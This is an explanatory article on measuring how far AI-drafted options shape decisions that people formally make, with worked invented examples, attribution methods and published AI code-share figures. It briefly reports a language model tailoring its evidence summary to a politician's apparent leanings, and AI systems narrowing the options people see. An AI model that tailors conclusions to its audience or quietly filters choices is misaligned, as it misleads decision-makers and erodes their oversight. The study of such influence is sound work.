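# Tracking where adopted options come from when people decide with AI

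## How AI-drafted options enter a decision

Organizations use AI systems to prepare decisions as well as to carry them out. For example, a staff member describes a problem to a chatbot, which returns several options with an argument for each. The staff member passes some of them on to a manager, a committee or a minister, who picks one. Whoever decides has the final say but may still have lost some influence over the outcome, because the chatbot's output partly determined which options were available. One way to study this loss is to use an organization's records to trace where its adopted options came from.

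An *option* is a course of action that someone presents to a decision-maker as a possible choice. It is an *AI-drafted option* if an AI system was the first to put it into words, regardless of who had the idea. The *adopted text* is the final approved wording of the decision.

AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* collects several examples of AI use in the German government. Chancellor Friedrich Merz described trying an AI tool on a pension law and finding its suggestions astonishing, "even down to specific wording". Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots. He gives the chatbot his unsorted thoughts, asks for a structure and two or three further ideas, thinks about the answer and repeats the process, usually four or five times.

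### One decision from start to finish

In this invented example, a city transport department makes 100 decisions a year. For each one, staff write the director a memo with four options, three drafted by AI and one by staff. Over a year the director reads 400 options, 300 of them AI-drafted, and adopts 100.

One of the invented department's decisions begins with late buses on Mill Street, a narrow road that passes a school. A planner writes that the problem is late buses. If she had written that too many cars use the street, a different set of remedies would have followed. A person usually states the problem, but an AI system can contribute, for instance by summarizing the passenger complaints that brought the street to her attention. It can also help clarify the statement. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) describes a seven-stage process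 in which the model looks for ambiguities and generates clarifying questions, which a human answers from knowledge of the field.

Next the planner writes a prompt. She gives the system the problem, a budget ceiling and the remark that the director dislikes losing parking spaces, and she asks for seven options. She chose these constraints, but their effect is hard to foresee. In a small test, AlgorithmWatch had a language model answer two emails about AI regulation, both of which asked what the evidence most strongly supports. The reply to a center-left politician's office found more support for strong regulation, while the reply to a center-right politician's office found more support for caution about sweeping regulation. The model gave its confidence as medium both times. The emails differed in the worries they expressed as well as in their senders, so the test doesn't show which difference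 changed the answer, and in other cases similar changes had no such effect. The planner's remark about parking is similar context, and it may keep options off the list before she has seen any.

The system returns its seven options, including a bus lane at peak hours, traffic lights that favor buses and a relocated stop, with a paragraph of reasons for each. The planner writes an eighth herself, a ban on through traffic while children arrive and leave. At the drafting step, an AI system can contribute both ideas and wording. A person can contribute a whole option, or only a hint in the prompt that the system writes up. After four or five rounds like Wildberger's, a user might struggle to say which ideas were their own.

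The memo has room for four options, so the planner strikes out four of the AI drafts, one for its cost, two because they resemble the bus lane, and one because she expects the director to hate it. An AI system can make the cuts instead. If she had asked for the three best ideas, the system would have returned only three, and she would never have seen any weaker candidates. Other options are missing even though nobody rejected them. Neither the planner nor the AI system suggested sending the buses down the next street, for example. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the research institute RAND, says in the institute's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that the options an AI system excludes "are just not there anymore", so people would not even know about them.

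The planner then sets out the shortlist, with the bus lane first and marked "recommended". The order, the summaries and the label may be her work or the system's. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that people encounter important decisions through institutionally authorized descriptions of what is realistic, responsible or risky. A memo's three-line summary of each option is a small example of such a description.

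The director reads the memo and chooses the bus lane. He makes this choice himself, though if he is short of time he may first ask a chatbot to summarize or rank the options. He then edits the option, changing the permanent lane to a twelve-month trial, and a lawyer adds a clause about deliveries. Either of them may type the change or tell the AI system to make it. Finally, the director approves the adopted text by signing it, which only he can do in this invented department, and it goes into the file.

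### Power over what comes up for decision

The file on Mill Street names the director as the person who decided. Political scientists in the 1960s disagreed about how much evidence of that kind can show about power. Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961) examined New Haven's decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and treated the people who successfully initiated proposals as the most influential. Different people led in each field, which suggested that power was widely spread. Bachrach and Baratz replied in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that this approach misses a second face of power, which people exercise when they keep a matter from coming up for decision at all.

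A year later, in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) described "nondecision-making", the practice of confining decisions to "safe" issues by shaping a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. The part of this idea that applies to drafting is *agenda control*, or power over which options reach the people who decide. "Power" is used more loosely here than in the 1963 paper, which reserved the word for cases where two parties want different things and one gives way for fear of a penalty. Where there was no such threat, the paper called it influence. A chatbot doesn't threaten the director, but agenda control in the looser sense needs no threat. It may lie with the system's developer or with the planner who wrote the prompt, or it may arise without anyone intending it.

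Suppose the invented planner had left her own option, the traffic ban, out of the memo. The director could still have chosen the bus lane and signed exactly the same text, so the signature doesn't show whether the director rejected the ban or never heard of it. A vote has the same defect. If a committee of five backs the bus lane unanimously, the count records only a preference among the options presented, and the vote could be unanimous just as easily because the alternatives were weak as because the proposal was strong. This matters well beyond one department because voting is one of the explicit mechanisms by which people keep large social systems in line with their interests, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). AI systems could draft every option on the ballot while people went on voting and every count was accurate.

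A long run of approvals can also mislead in the opposite direction. Bachrach and Baratz illustrate the political scientist C. J. Friedrich's "rule of anticipated reactions" with a president who sends Congress only the bills that a majority is likely to accept. Congress passes them all, but this doesn't show that the president has power over Congress, because he is adapting to it. An AI system that fits its options to the director's known dislikes is similar. If the director approves draft after draft, this may be a sign that his tastes determine what the AI drafts.

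Few records show separately who proposed an option and who chose it. One that does is *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report by the developers of the language model of that name on how they built it. Staff stated who had proposed and who had selected the option in 567 decisions about methods. Humans made the final choice in 85.5% of them, but AI systems had proposed the option in 64.6%. In 55.4%, an AI system proposed the option and a human selected it, so about two thirds of the options humans chose came from AI, which a record of final choices alone would not show. For decisions about goals or scope, that share was only 16.9%, so the staff still largely set their own problems. These figures come from the staff's own reports about a single project, and the developers had a product to present. The published percentages also do not distinguish choosing among several proposals from approving the only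 one.

The people making a decision may not notice how AI has shaped it. Recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) insisted that hiring decisions were theirs; one said, "I'm the deciding factor, right?" However, AI systems in their workflows generated or summarized job qualifications, interview questions, scoring rubrics and interview highlights, and many recruiters rarely questioned or checked the output. Such interviews cannot establish how common this pattern is, but they do show that a person's sincere claim to control a decision is weak evidence that they do.

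Official statements can be even less informative. When AlgorithmWatch requested Wildberger's prompts under freedom of information rules, his ministry answered that he had used no chatbots in his capacity as minister, although he had described his daily chatbot sessions in the press. British guidance calls for officials to review and validate AI output. AlgorithmWatch points out that this assumes the reviewer can identify what the AI contributed.

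Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that nobody had made the concept of a nondecision into a useful analytic tool, and that it conflated covert control with a more general bias in how a community works. The second objection also applies to AI drafting, where an option may be missing because someone instructed the system to leave it out or because the system's training made the option unlikely to appear. The memo looks the same in both cases. As for the first objection, drafting with AI may be easier to study than the city politics of the 1960s. Debnam held that the ordinary analysis of decisions could meet all the demands of the concept, and the planner's four deletions are themselves small decisions. A researcher can examine each one if the planner keeps the chat and her notes, but can't examine the bus route that neither the planner nor the system thought of, because it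 left no record.

### Three proposed indicators

A measure of agenda control must also use records from before the final approval, because the approval itself shows so little about who controlled the agenda. Three candidate measures require only the drafts, the memo and the adopted text.

The *AI-drafted share* is the fraction of final decisions in which people adopt an AI-drafted option. The *first-option acceptance rate* is the fraction of decisions in which people adopt the option they saw first. *Edit distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn a draft into the adopted text.

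All three have only been proposed as measures of agenda control. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) lists AI agenda control among three routes by which people lose their collective agency, and states that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the loss. RAND wants to offer "agency audits" to governments and companies but is still developing them. *I started with a workplace question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also treats indicators of how often AI shapes consequential decisions as work still to be done.

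Four web searches in October 2026 found no institution that publishes any of the three indicators as a regular series about agenda control. The searches did not cover news, so they may have missed such a series. The closest result was *Tracking AI Influence*, a website that gathers metrics of AI's influence over economic, cultural and social systems. Its introduction is about society as a whole and does not mention who drafts the options in a decision.

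Researchers do measure some related quantities, such as the override rate, which is the proportion of AI recommendations that a team reverses. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) found reference points for this rate in earlier studies but no base rate. Clinicians, for example, override about 90% of alerts from decision-support software (49% to 96% across studies), but dismissing an alert that interrupts one's work is different from reversing work that one has delegated. The override rate also leaves out options that were dropped earlier, because people can only override recommendations that reach them.

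*Who's in Charge?* (2026) includes a scale that rates how far a conversation with an AI system could lead users into actions that do not express their own values. A conversation scores zero if the AI helps the user explore options and think a decision through while the user keeps full agency over the choice. The invented planner's session on Mill Street could well score zero, although seven of her eight options came from the system.

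## Deciding whether an option came from a person or an AI system

All three indicators depend on an *attribution rule*, a stated procedure for deciding whether an option or a passage came from a person or an AI system. Suppose an official in the invented transport department types "night buses on route 9" into a chatbot, which returns a polished proposal with a timetable, a cost estimate and a paragraph on shift workers. Because the official had the idea but the chatbot wrote nearly all of the words, one colleague could reasonably record the option as human and another could reasonably record it as AI.

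The definition of an AI-drafted option doesn't fully settle how to classify the route 9 option, because the official put it into words first, though in only five words. The department needs a convention for how much wording counts. It could go by who or what wrote the first version complete enough for the director's memo, which would make this option AI-drafted.

That label still leaves out whose idea it was, so a good record has one code for the idea and another for the wording. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) uses this split in a task for language models. A model reads a text and judges separately who originated its ideas and who wrote its prose, and the possible answers are human, AI or both. In the invented department, the two codes could come out like this:

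| What happened (invented) | Idea | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| The official types "night buses on route 9" and the chatbot writes the proposal | Human | AI |
| The chatbot suggests night buses and the official writes the proposal | AI | Human |
| The official asks how to help shift workers, and the chatbot suggests night buses and writes the proposal | AI | AI |
| The official writes the proposal and the chatbot corrects the spelling | Human | Human |

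A rule based only on wording leaves out the chatbot's contribution whenever an official writes up its suggestion in her own words. Neither code records who chose the problem. Here, the official chose it when she asked about shift workers.

### Units and categories

An attribution rule also needs a unit, which may be the whole decision, the option, the clause or a short sequence of words. On Mill Street, the chatbot drafted the bus lane, the director limited it to a twelve-month trial and a lawyer added a clause about deliveries. If the unit is the decision, Mill Street gets a single label, AI-drafted. If the adopted text has five clauses and the chatbot wrote three of them, the AI share by clause is 60%. The share by words could be different. The lawyer's clause might have forty words and the director's limit three ("for twelve months"), although the limit probably changes the policy more.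 Counting by option has the further advantage of including options the director turned down, which leave no words in the adopted text.

Two categories, human and AI, are rarely enough. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) points out that such a label doesn't show how proofreading, revising and rewriting each shaped the same passage in turn. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (Zou, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) adds a hybrid category for ideas. It classifies the idea in each AI-written sentence by comparing the sentence with what the human supplied. The idea is human if it follows entirely from that material, hybrid if it follows partly, and AI if nothing in the material supports it.

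They tried this on simulated peer reviews of scientific papers. When a language model only paraphrased a complete human review, 82% to 91% of the sentences still carried human ideas, depending on the model. When the model expanded three to five human criticisms into a full review, 7% to 27% of the sentences were human and 69% to 86% were hybrid. The route 9 proposal resembles the expanded reviews, because the official's five words specify the service but not the timetable or the cost. The language model GPT-4o assigned these labels, so the percentages depend on how one model separated ideas from their elaboration.

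Zou and colleagues tested software that judges origin from the finished text alone, without any record of how people wrote it. Its F1 score, which combines how many of the assigned labels are correct with how many of the cases the software finds, was roughly 90% on their original test sentences. The score fell to about 60% after they rewrote the AI-written sentences to remove cues of style, because the software had partly learned to recognize AI prose rather than AI ideas.

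Asking the people involved can also give wrong answers. *Who Asked for This?* cites earlier research in which people misremembered whether ideas and text came from themselves or from AI, especially when they had mixed the two. Feelings of ownership are no more reliable. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) had 176 people write with an AI assistant, which imitated the person's own style for half of them. That half put about five percentage points more AI wording into their texts than the others did, yet felt more strongly that the texts were theirs.

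### Matching the final text against the conversation

An organization can instead keep the conversation with the AI system and compare it with the final text. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, did this for people writing short texts with a chatbot. Their rule works on *n-grams*, which are sequences of n consecutive words (strictly, of tokens, the units into which software splits a text). For each n-gram in the final text, the procedure is:

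1. Search everything the AI wrote in the conversation. If the n-gram isn't there, it doesn't count as AI text.
2. If it is there, find the earliest AI output that contains it.
3. Read the prompt that produced this output. If the prompt already contained the n-gram, the user wrote it first and it doesn't count as AI text.
4. If the prompt didn't contain it, count it as AI text.

*Adoption*, written A, is the resulting fraction:

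A = (number of AI-attributable n-grams) ÷ (total number of n-grams in the final text)

In a shortened version of the route 9 example, the chatbot answers the official's prompt with "Introduce night buses on route 9 every thirty minutes until 3 a.m." The director adopts "Run night buses on route 9 every thirty minutes on weekends." The adopted text has eleven words, so it has nine three-word sequences. "Night buses on", "buses on route" and "on route 9" appear in the chatbot's answer, but they were already in the prompt. "Route 9 every", "9 every thirty" and "every thirty minutes" appear in the answer and not in the prompt, so they count as AI text. The other three sequences contain words that the director changed or added. Adoption is 3/9, or 33%.

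A version in the paper's appendix counts words instead of sequences. Five words are inside the AI-attributable sequences, so this version gives 5/11, or 45%. The two versions give closer results when the AI passages are long compared with n.

The choice of n matters more. With n = 10, adoption in the example is zero, because no run of ten words survived the director's changes. Long texts can also score zero. If someone replaces every tenth word of an AI draft, every ten-word sequence contains a replacement, although nine tenths of the words are still the AI's. With n = 3, the same text scores about 70%. But short sequences can overstate adoption, because two writers can easily produce the same three words by chance.

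### Where the rule goes wrong

Analysts look for the earliest output because users often quote the AI's words back to it, for example to ask for a shorter version of a sentence. If an analyst checked the prompt for a later output instead, the AI's own phrase would seem to have come from the user.

However, the rule covers only the one prompt that produced the earliest match. Suppose the official types "night buses on route 9" and the chatbot responds with a question about money. She answers "about 200,000 a year, now write it up", and the chatbot writes the proposal. The proposal is the first output that contains her phrase, but the prompt that produced it doesn't contain the phrase, so the rule counts it as AI text. An analyst could correct this by checking every prompt up to that point.

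The official's own notes cause a similar error. If she wrote a phrase in a notebook or last year's memo but never typed it into the chat, and the chatbot also produces it, the phrase counts as AI text. Jo and Raghavan saved a snapshot of each participant's text every five seconds. These snapshots could show whether a phrase was already on the page when the AI produced it, but the rule as stated uses only the conversation.

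Another method labels text as it is added to the document. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) analyzes 1,447 sessions in which 63 writers composed stories and essays with suggestions from the language model GPT-3. The records tag every insertion as the user's or the AI's, and replaying a session shows which characters from each source remain at the end. This method would count anything the official typed as hers, including an AI sentence she retyped by hand. It would also count a suggestion as the AI's even if it merely repeated her own words.

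Some words come from neither the person nor the AI system. In one of Jo and Raghavan's tasks, participants received a list of facts about a camera, including its colors and 5× optical zoom. If a participant pasted the list into a prompt, the rule would attribute those phrases to the participant, though the researchers had written them. An organization's options also contain wording from statutes, templates and earlier decisions, so its records probably need a category for outside sources.

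Rewriting causes the most trouble for attribution. If the official pastes in her own rough page and the chatbot rewrites it, most of the new sequences count as AI text even though she supplied the content. If she takes the chatbot's suggestion and writes it up in her own words, measured adoption is close to zero. Requests to rewrite text may be common, since 38% of the 357 requests in the story-writing task asked the AI to condense, restructure or otherwise edit.

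### Matching by meaning

A rule can catch paraphrase if it compares meanings instead of words. The usual tool is an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Cosine similarity* measures how close two lists are, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction. In a second version of their measure, Jo and Raghavan split the final text into sentences or similar spans. For each span, they looked for the first AI output containing a span with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 to it. As before, they didn't count the span as AI text if the user's prompt also matched it.

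The similarity score at which two texts count as a match is a matter of judgment. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026), which looks for copying between the states' guidance documents for schools, treats 0.80 as a close paraphrase, 0.90 as a near-duplicate and 0.98 as verbatim. A high score can also be misleading. *Project Alexandria* (2025) tested embeddings on scientific abstracts and found that an abstract with its words shuffled often still scored as highly similar to the original. Cosine similarity could not separate texts whose facts matched from texts whose facts did not. This is a problem when comparing options, because "close Mill Street to cars" and "close Mill Street to buses" are very different but would probably score as highly similar.

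Even a correct match doesn't show that one party took the idea from the other. In Zou and colleagues' peer reviews, 44.5% of AI ideas and 18.0% of human ideas were generic to the field, meaning that a reviewer could have offered them without seeing the paper. A bus lane is a generic remedy for late buses, so the planner on Mill Street may well have thought of it before the chatbot listed it. A match on something unusual, such as a delivery window set around one bakery's opening hours, would be much better evidence.

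### Two randomized trials

Jo and Raghavan applied their rule in two randomized trials. In the first, 200 people wrote a short story of 250 to 350 words. In the second, 400 people wrote a pitch of 100 to 125 words for the camera. Half of the participants in each trial had access to a chatbot. The instructions tied the bonus to originality for half of the participants and to technical quality for the rest. The software blocked pasting from other windows, so the saved conversations should contain nearly all of the AI text that people used, a level of completeness that few offices' records could match.

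They set n to 10 for the stories and 3 for the pitches. Ten words are nearly a tenth of a pitch, so with n = 10 a small edit would hide a lot of reuse. The results correlated with those from other sequence lengths and from the embedding version at 0.94 or higher in the first trial and 0.89 or higher in the second. The measures therefore rank participants similarly, but their adoption levels can differ, and levels in the second trial were lower throughout with n = 10. The correlation also doesn't validate the rule, because the word and embedding versions both look for the earliest output and check only its prompt, so they can make the same mistake.

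In both trials, most people either kept a large part of the AI's text or used very little of it. This makes it easier to label adoption as yes or no, because fewer texts lie near a cutoff in the middle. It also makes averages less informative, because a middling average may describe hardly any of the texts.

In the second trial, median adoption was 0.67 among people offered a bonus for originality and 0.87 among people offered a bonus for quality. Both groups had the same chatbot and described the same camera, so the share of AI wording seems to depend on what the writers thought would be rewarded. Jo and Raghavan had not planned the adoption analysis and present it as descriptive. Counting requests for drafts would have been a poor way to measure adoption, because 91% and 83% of the people with AI access in the two trials asked for at least one complete draft, and many of them used little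 of it.

The first trial also shows that a rule about words can miss some of the AI's influence. The AI's first drafts were much more similar to one another than stories that people wrote alone, both in wording and by embedding measures. By the time participants submitted their stories, the difference in wording had almost disappeared, but most embedding measures still showed more similarity among the AI-assisted stories. The participants had apparently replaced many of the AI's words while keeping some of its narrative structure or style. In the second trial, the difference in wording persisted, perhaps because a short pitch about a fixed product leaves less room for variety. These comparisons apply to groups of texts and can't show where any single story came from. Still, an organization that saw little AI wording in its adopted texts could not conclude that the AI had little effect on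 them.

### Tracing laws to model bills

Political scientists had a similar problem before chatbots existed. Interest groups in the United States write *model bills*, drafts that state lawmakers can introduce as their own. To find bills copied from these drafts, DSSG's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)* compares state bills with 2,400 pieces of model legislation. It uses the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists developed to match genetic sequences. The algorithm finds the pair of passages with the highest score, adding 2 points for each matching word and subtracting 1 for each mismatch or gap.

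The chatbot's route 9 sentence and the director's version share a run of eight words, from "night" to "minutes", so they score 16. DSSG got a decent set of matches by keeping only scores above 100, which require more than fifty matching words. Many options in a memo are shorter than that, so an organization would need a lower cutoff and have to accept more false matches.

Because the algorithm allows small differences, it can join fragments that an n-gram search would treat separately. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of bills from Alaska and North Carolina that both propose a "compact for a balanced budget". One bill adds "new sections" containing an article 6 and the other adds "a new article" numbered 80, but the algorithm skips these differences and finds one long match.

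A bigger difficulty is boilerplate, such as "Be It Enacted by the Senate and General Assembly", which matches across many bills and has nothing to do with policy. Linder and colleagues reduce its weight by comparing each matched passage with 1,000 random matches from other bills:

adjusted score = original score × (1 − average cosine similarity to the random matches)

Cosine similarity here compares vocabularies rather than embeddings. A passage that resembles text everywhere has its score reduced toward zero. The transport department would need a similar correction if all its memos opened with the same sentence.

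They tested the method on 1,000 bills that an association of state legislatures had grouped by subject. Pairs with scores above 100 were very often in the same group, so a high score was good evidence of a shared policy. But most pairs in the same group scored lower, which made a low score poor evidence against one. Furnas explains that this is partly because Smith-Waterman finds exact reuse, with or without insertions. DSSG warns that its tool treats synonyms as mismatches and misses bills that someone rewrote to avoid detection. The tool also can't match against model bills that aren't public. An organization that saves its AI conversations is better off here because it has all the source texts.

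In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin come closest to coding ideas and wording separately. They used nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a business lobbying group and classified state bills by whether they shared a proposal's underlying concepts or its specific language. They estimate that lawmakers derived 10,370 bills from these proposals between 1995 and 2013, and that 1,573 of them became law. USA TODAY, *The Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity applied a stricter test to a wider range of model legislation. They found at least 10,000 bills over eight years that were almost entirely copies, more than 2,100 of which became law. The totals for introduced bills are close, but they come from different sources, years and rules, so neither confirms the other.

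Matching alone doesn't show who copied whom, and *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* reports shared phrases without any direction of influence. Dates help, but only to show when an idea first appeared in a particular record. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp note in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislation* that the Affordable Care Act's requirement to buy health insurance first emerged in Congress in Republican bills of 1993, though somebody may have had the idea earlier. Similarly, time stamps on a chat can show when the words "night buses" first appeared there, but not when the official first thought of them.

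### Coding ideas by hand

Researchers can also study ideas without matching text. For *Types of Organizational Decision Processes* (1984), the management scholar Paul Nutt profiled 78 decisions and sorted them by how the organization had arrived at a solution. Some organizations copied a practice they had seen elsewhere or chose among ready-made solutions. Others evaluated an idea that was already available, searched for an idea, or developed something new.

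Nutt's categories are more detailed than a choice between human and AI. If the planner took the Mill Street bus lane from a neighboring city's plan, she didn't originate it, and a chatbot that reproduced the same plan wouldn't have originated it either. A coder can learn this by interviewing the planner, but not by comparing the chat with the adopted text. However, interviews rely on memory, and coding takes a lot of work. Linder and colleagues avoid human coders when they correct for boilerplate, citing cost and coding error.

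The usual check on coding error is to have two people code the same cases independently and measure how often they agree. Suppose two coders in the invented department decide whether the idea behind each of the year's 100 adopted options came from a person or from AI. Both choose AI for 75 options and both choose human for 10. They disagree about the other 15, and in total the first coder chooses AI 80 times and the second 85 times. They agree on 85% of the cases, which sounds good, but two coders who choose AI this often would agree on many cases by luck. The expected agreement by chance is 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

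kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.71) ÷ (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so these coders are only about halfway between the two. Their 15 disagreements are worth reading because several may be cases like route 9 that the written rule doesn't cover. Better instructions could then raise the agreement, but the codes would still be wrong if both coders relied on the same interview, in which the official sincerely remembered the chatbot's idea as her own.

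## The share of final decisions drawn from AI-drafted options

After an organization has labelled its options under an attribution rule, it can count how many of its decisions came from AI drafts:

AI-drafted share = (final decisions that adopted an AI-drafted option) ÷ (all final decisions)

In the invented transport department, the director adopts an AI-drafted option in 84 of the year's 100 decisions and a staff-drafted option in the other 16, so the share is 84%.

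The share depends on which decisions go in the denominator, and that can be hard to settle. Suppose the director also signs 50 permit renewals a year, on a standard form that staff prepare without AI. If the department counts these as decisions, the share drops to 84/150, or 56%, even though he handled the other 100 decisions the same way. A department could also raise its share by leaving out every decision for which staff didn't use a chatbot. A published share therefore means little unless it comes with a definition of what counts as a decision.

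Some outcomes don't have a clear origin. If the director sends a memo back, there is no final decision to count yet. If he leaves Mill Street as it is, he has made a final decision that nobody had to draft, so "no change" probably needs its own category. If he combines an AI-drafted bus lane with the planner's traffic ban, the department could count half a decision for the AI and half for the planner, or report combinations separately.

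### Comparing the share with chance

AI drafted 300 of the 400 options in the director's memos. If he had picked an option from each memo at random, he would have adopted about 75 AI drafts, or 75%. His actual share was 84%, so the gap to explain is nine percentage points. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large, since random picks would give 84 or more AI drafts about 2% of the time. With fewer decisions, a similar gap would be much harder to distinguish from chance. In a department that made 20 decisions a year, random picks would give 17 or more AI drafts (85%) about 23% of the time.

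Another comparison uses the adoption rate for each kind of option. The director adopted 84 of 300 AI-drafted options (28%) and 16 of 100 staff-drafted options (16%), so an AI-drafted option was 1.75 times (28/16) as likely to be adopted as a staff-drafted one.

This ratio is useful when the mix of options changes. Suppose that next year each memo has two AI drafts and two staff drafts, and the director adopts 64 of the AI drafts. He adopts 32% of the AI drafts and 18% of the staff drafts, a ratio of 1.78, so his choices favor AI drafts about as much as before. The AI-drafted share still falls by 20 points because the planners changed the mix of drafts in the memos.

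Yearly totals can mislead if the mix of AI and staff drafts varies between memos. Imagine that 50 of the 100 memos contained four AI drafts and the other 50 contained two AI drafts and two staff drafts. The totals are still 300 AI drafts and 100 staff drafts. But in the first 50 memos the director could only adopt an AI draft, so those decisions are not evidence of his preferences. In the other 50, he adopted 34 of the 100 AI drafts and 16 of the 100 staff drafts, a ratio of about 2.1. The department should compare options within each memo before adding up the results.

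The result also depends on the stage at which the department counts options. On Mill Street, the chatbot drafted seven options and the planner drafted one, then the planner cut four of the chatbot's. If every decision began this way, the chatbot would have drafted 700 options over the year and staff 100. The director adopted 12% of the chatbot's original drafts (84 of 700) and 16% of the staff's, a ratio of 0.75. The department could truthfully report that AI drafts did better than staff drafts if it counted only the options that reached the director, or worse if it counted every option on the first list.

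None of these ratios shows why an option was adopted. The AI drafts may have been better, or the planners may have listed them first. If AI drafted every option in every memo, the share would be 100% whatever the director chose, and there would be no staff options to compare. Whether a high share means people have lost influence is a separate question.

### Reporting a range when records are missing

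Suppose the department loses the origin records for 10 of the 84 decisions. It still knows that 74 decisions adopted an AI draft and 16 adopted a staff draft, but it can't classify the other 10. The share would be 74% if all 10 adopted staff drafts and 84% if all 10 adopted AI drafts, so the department should report that range.

Excluding the 10 decisions with missing records gives 74/90, or 82%, which is a fair estimate only if those decisions resemble the other 90, and they may not. For example, an official who drafts options with a chatbot on her own phone leaves no record in the department's system, so AI drafts could easily be more common among the unknown cases.

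The missing records also weaken the comparison with chance. If the 10 options were staff drafts, only 290 of the 400 options were AI-drafted, and choosing at random would give an AI-drafted share of 72.5%. The low end of the range is barely above that, so the department could no longer be confident that its director favored AI drafts.

Disputed cases should be treated the same way as missing ones. In the invented example, two coders judged whether the idea behind each of the 100 adopted options came from AI. They agreed that it did for 75 and disagreed about 15, so the share of decisions with an AI idea could be anywhere from 75% to 90%.

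### Weighting decisions by their stakes

The plain share counts a new bus shelter the same as a new tram line. Most decisions in most organizations are routine, so routine decisions largely determine the share, and a big change in the important ones may not show up. In the table, 90 of the invented department's decisions are routine and cost 10,000 each, while 10 are major and cost 1 million each.

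| Decisions that adopted an AI draft (invented) | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Routine decisions (90) | 80 | 76 |
| Major decisions (10) | 4 | 8 |
| All decisions (100) | 84 | 84 |
| AI-drafted share | 84% | 84% |
| AI-drafted share weighted by cost | 44% | 80% |

The plain share stays at 84% while the number of major decisions that came from AI drafts doubles. The department computes the weighted share by dividing the total cost of the decisions that adopted an AI draft by the total cost of all decisions. Of the 10.9 million total each year, decisions that adopted an AI draft account for 4.8 million in year one and 8.76 million in year two.

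Cost is a convenient weight because the department already records it, but it is often a poor guide to importance. Closing a street outside a school costs little but could matter a great deal to the people who live there. Another possible weight is the price of the work. In a study of about 400,000 sessions with its programming tool Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic estimated the value of each task by comparing it with freelance job postings. By this measure, the value of the typical task rose by about 25% over seven months, which a count of sessions alone would miss. However, a freelance price reflects what it costs to get a task done, which may have little to do with the task's importance.

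If staff rate the stakes themselves, they should do it before they know which option won. Otherwise, someone who wants a low figure could rate the AI-drafted decisions as minor. Even then, a weighted share can be unstable, because one major decision in the table moves it by about nine points. Publishing the shares for routine and major decisions separately is safer and lets readers apply their own weights. *Atria Dawn* does something similar by reporting decisions about goals or scope separately, and finds that AI proposals played a much smaller part in them.

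### How AI companies count their own code and research

The closest thing to a regular series is the figures AI companies publish on how much of their code or research AI produces. Google's series is the longest. McKenna (2024), in *Over 25% of Google’s code is now written by AI*, reported that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code in October 2024. The headline omits the word "new", which changes the denominator to all of Google's code. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* gives 50% for fall 2025 and 75% for April 2026.

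The last of these comes from Google's chief executive, who wrote in *Cloud Next ‘26* (Pichai, 2026) that 75% of new code is "AI-generated and approved by engineers" but didn't explain how it was counted. Readers can't tell whether a line counts as AI-generated if an engineer rewrote half of it, or whether Google has used the same rule since 2024. If Google began counting more kinds of AI assistance during those 18 months, some of the rise would come from the change in counting.

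Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's language model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic's software can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code, which the 80% figure excludes.

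Anthropic considers its 80% figure conservative because the attribution software has gaps, and because the lines not attributed to Claude include some that other software generated automatically. Leaving out the lines the software misses gives a low estimate of Claude's share, just as the transport department gets the low end of its range by treating every decision with a lost record as a staff decision. Excluding the automatic lines from the total would also raise the share. In a hypothetical 100 lines, if Claude wrote 80, people wrote 10 and other software generated 10, Claude's share of the lines written by Claude or a person would be 89%. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company's August 2026 Risk Report attributes a "large majority" of merged code to Claude but gives no new percentage to replace the May figure.

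Counting lines of code is a poor substitute for counting decisions. One decision about how a program should work can lead to thousands of lines, while a change to a single number, such as the score at which a bank's software refuses a loan, may affect many people. An engineer who approves Claude's code is often reviewing one draft, whereas the transport director chooses among four options. Anthropic calls lines of code an imperfect measure because it captures quantity over quality. The company says that people supply the goal and no longer need to supply the method.

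Research speed gives some idea of how far AI's share of the work can differ from its contribution to progress. If Claude did 80% of the work and people did the remaining fifth at their old pace, one might expect research to go about five times as fast. But Benzinga reports that in August Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving even twice as fast as it would without AI.

AI also changes how much code there is. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If a little under 20% of that code was not attributed to Claude, that part could be up to 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. This estimate is rough because the 80% figure covers the whole company and the remainder includes automatically generated code. Even so, Claude's share being above 80% doesn't show that people write less code than before. Some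 of Claude's code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes for a class of errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years.

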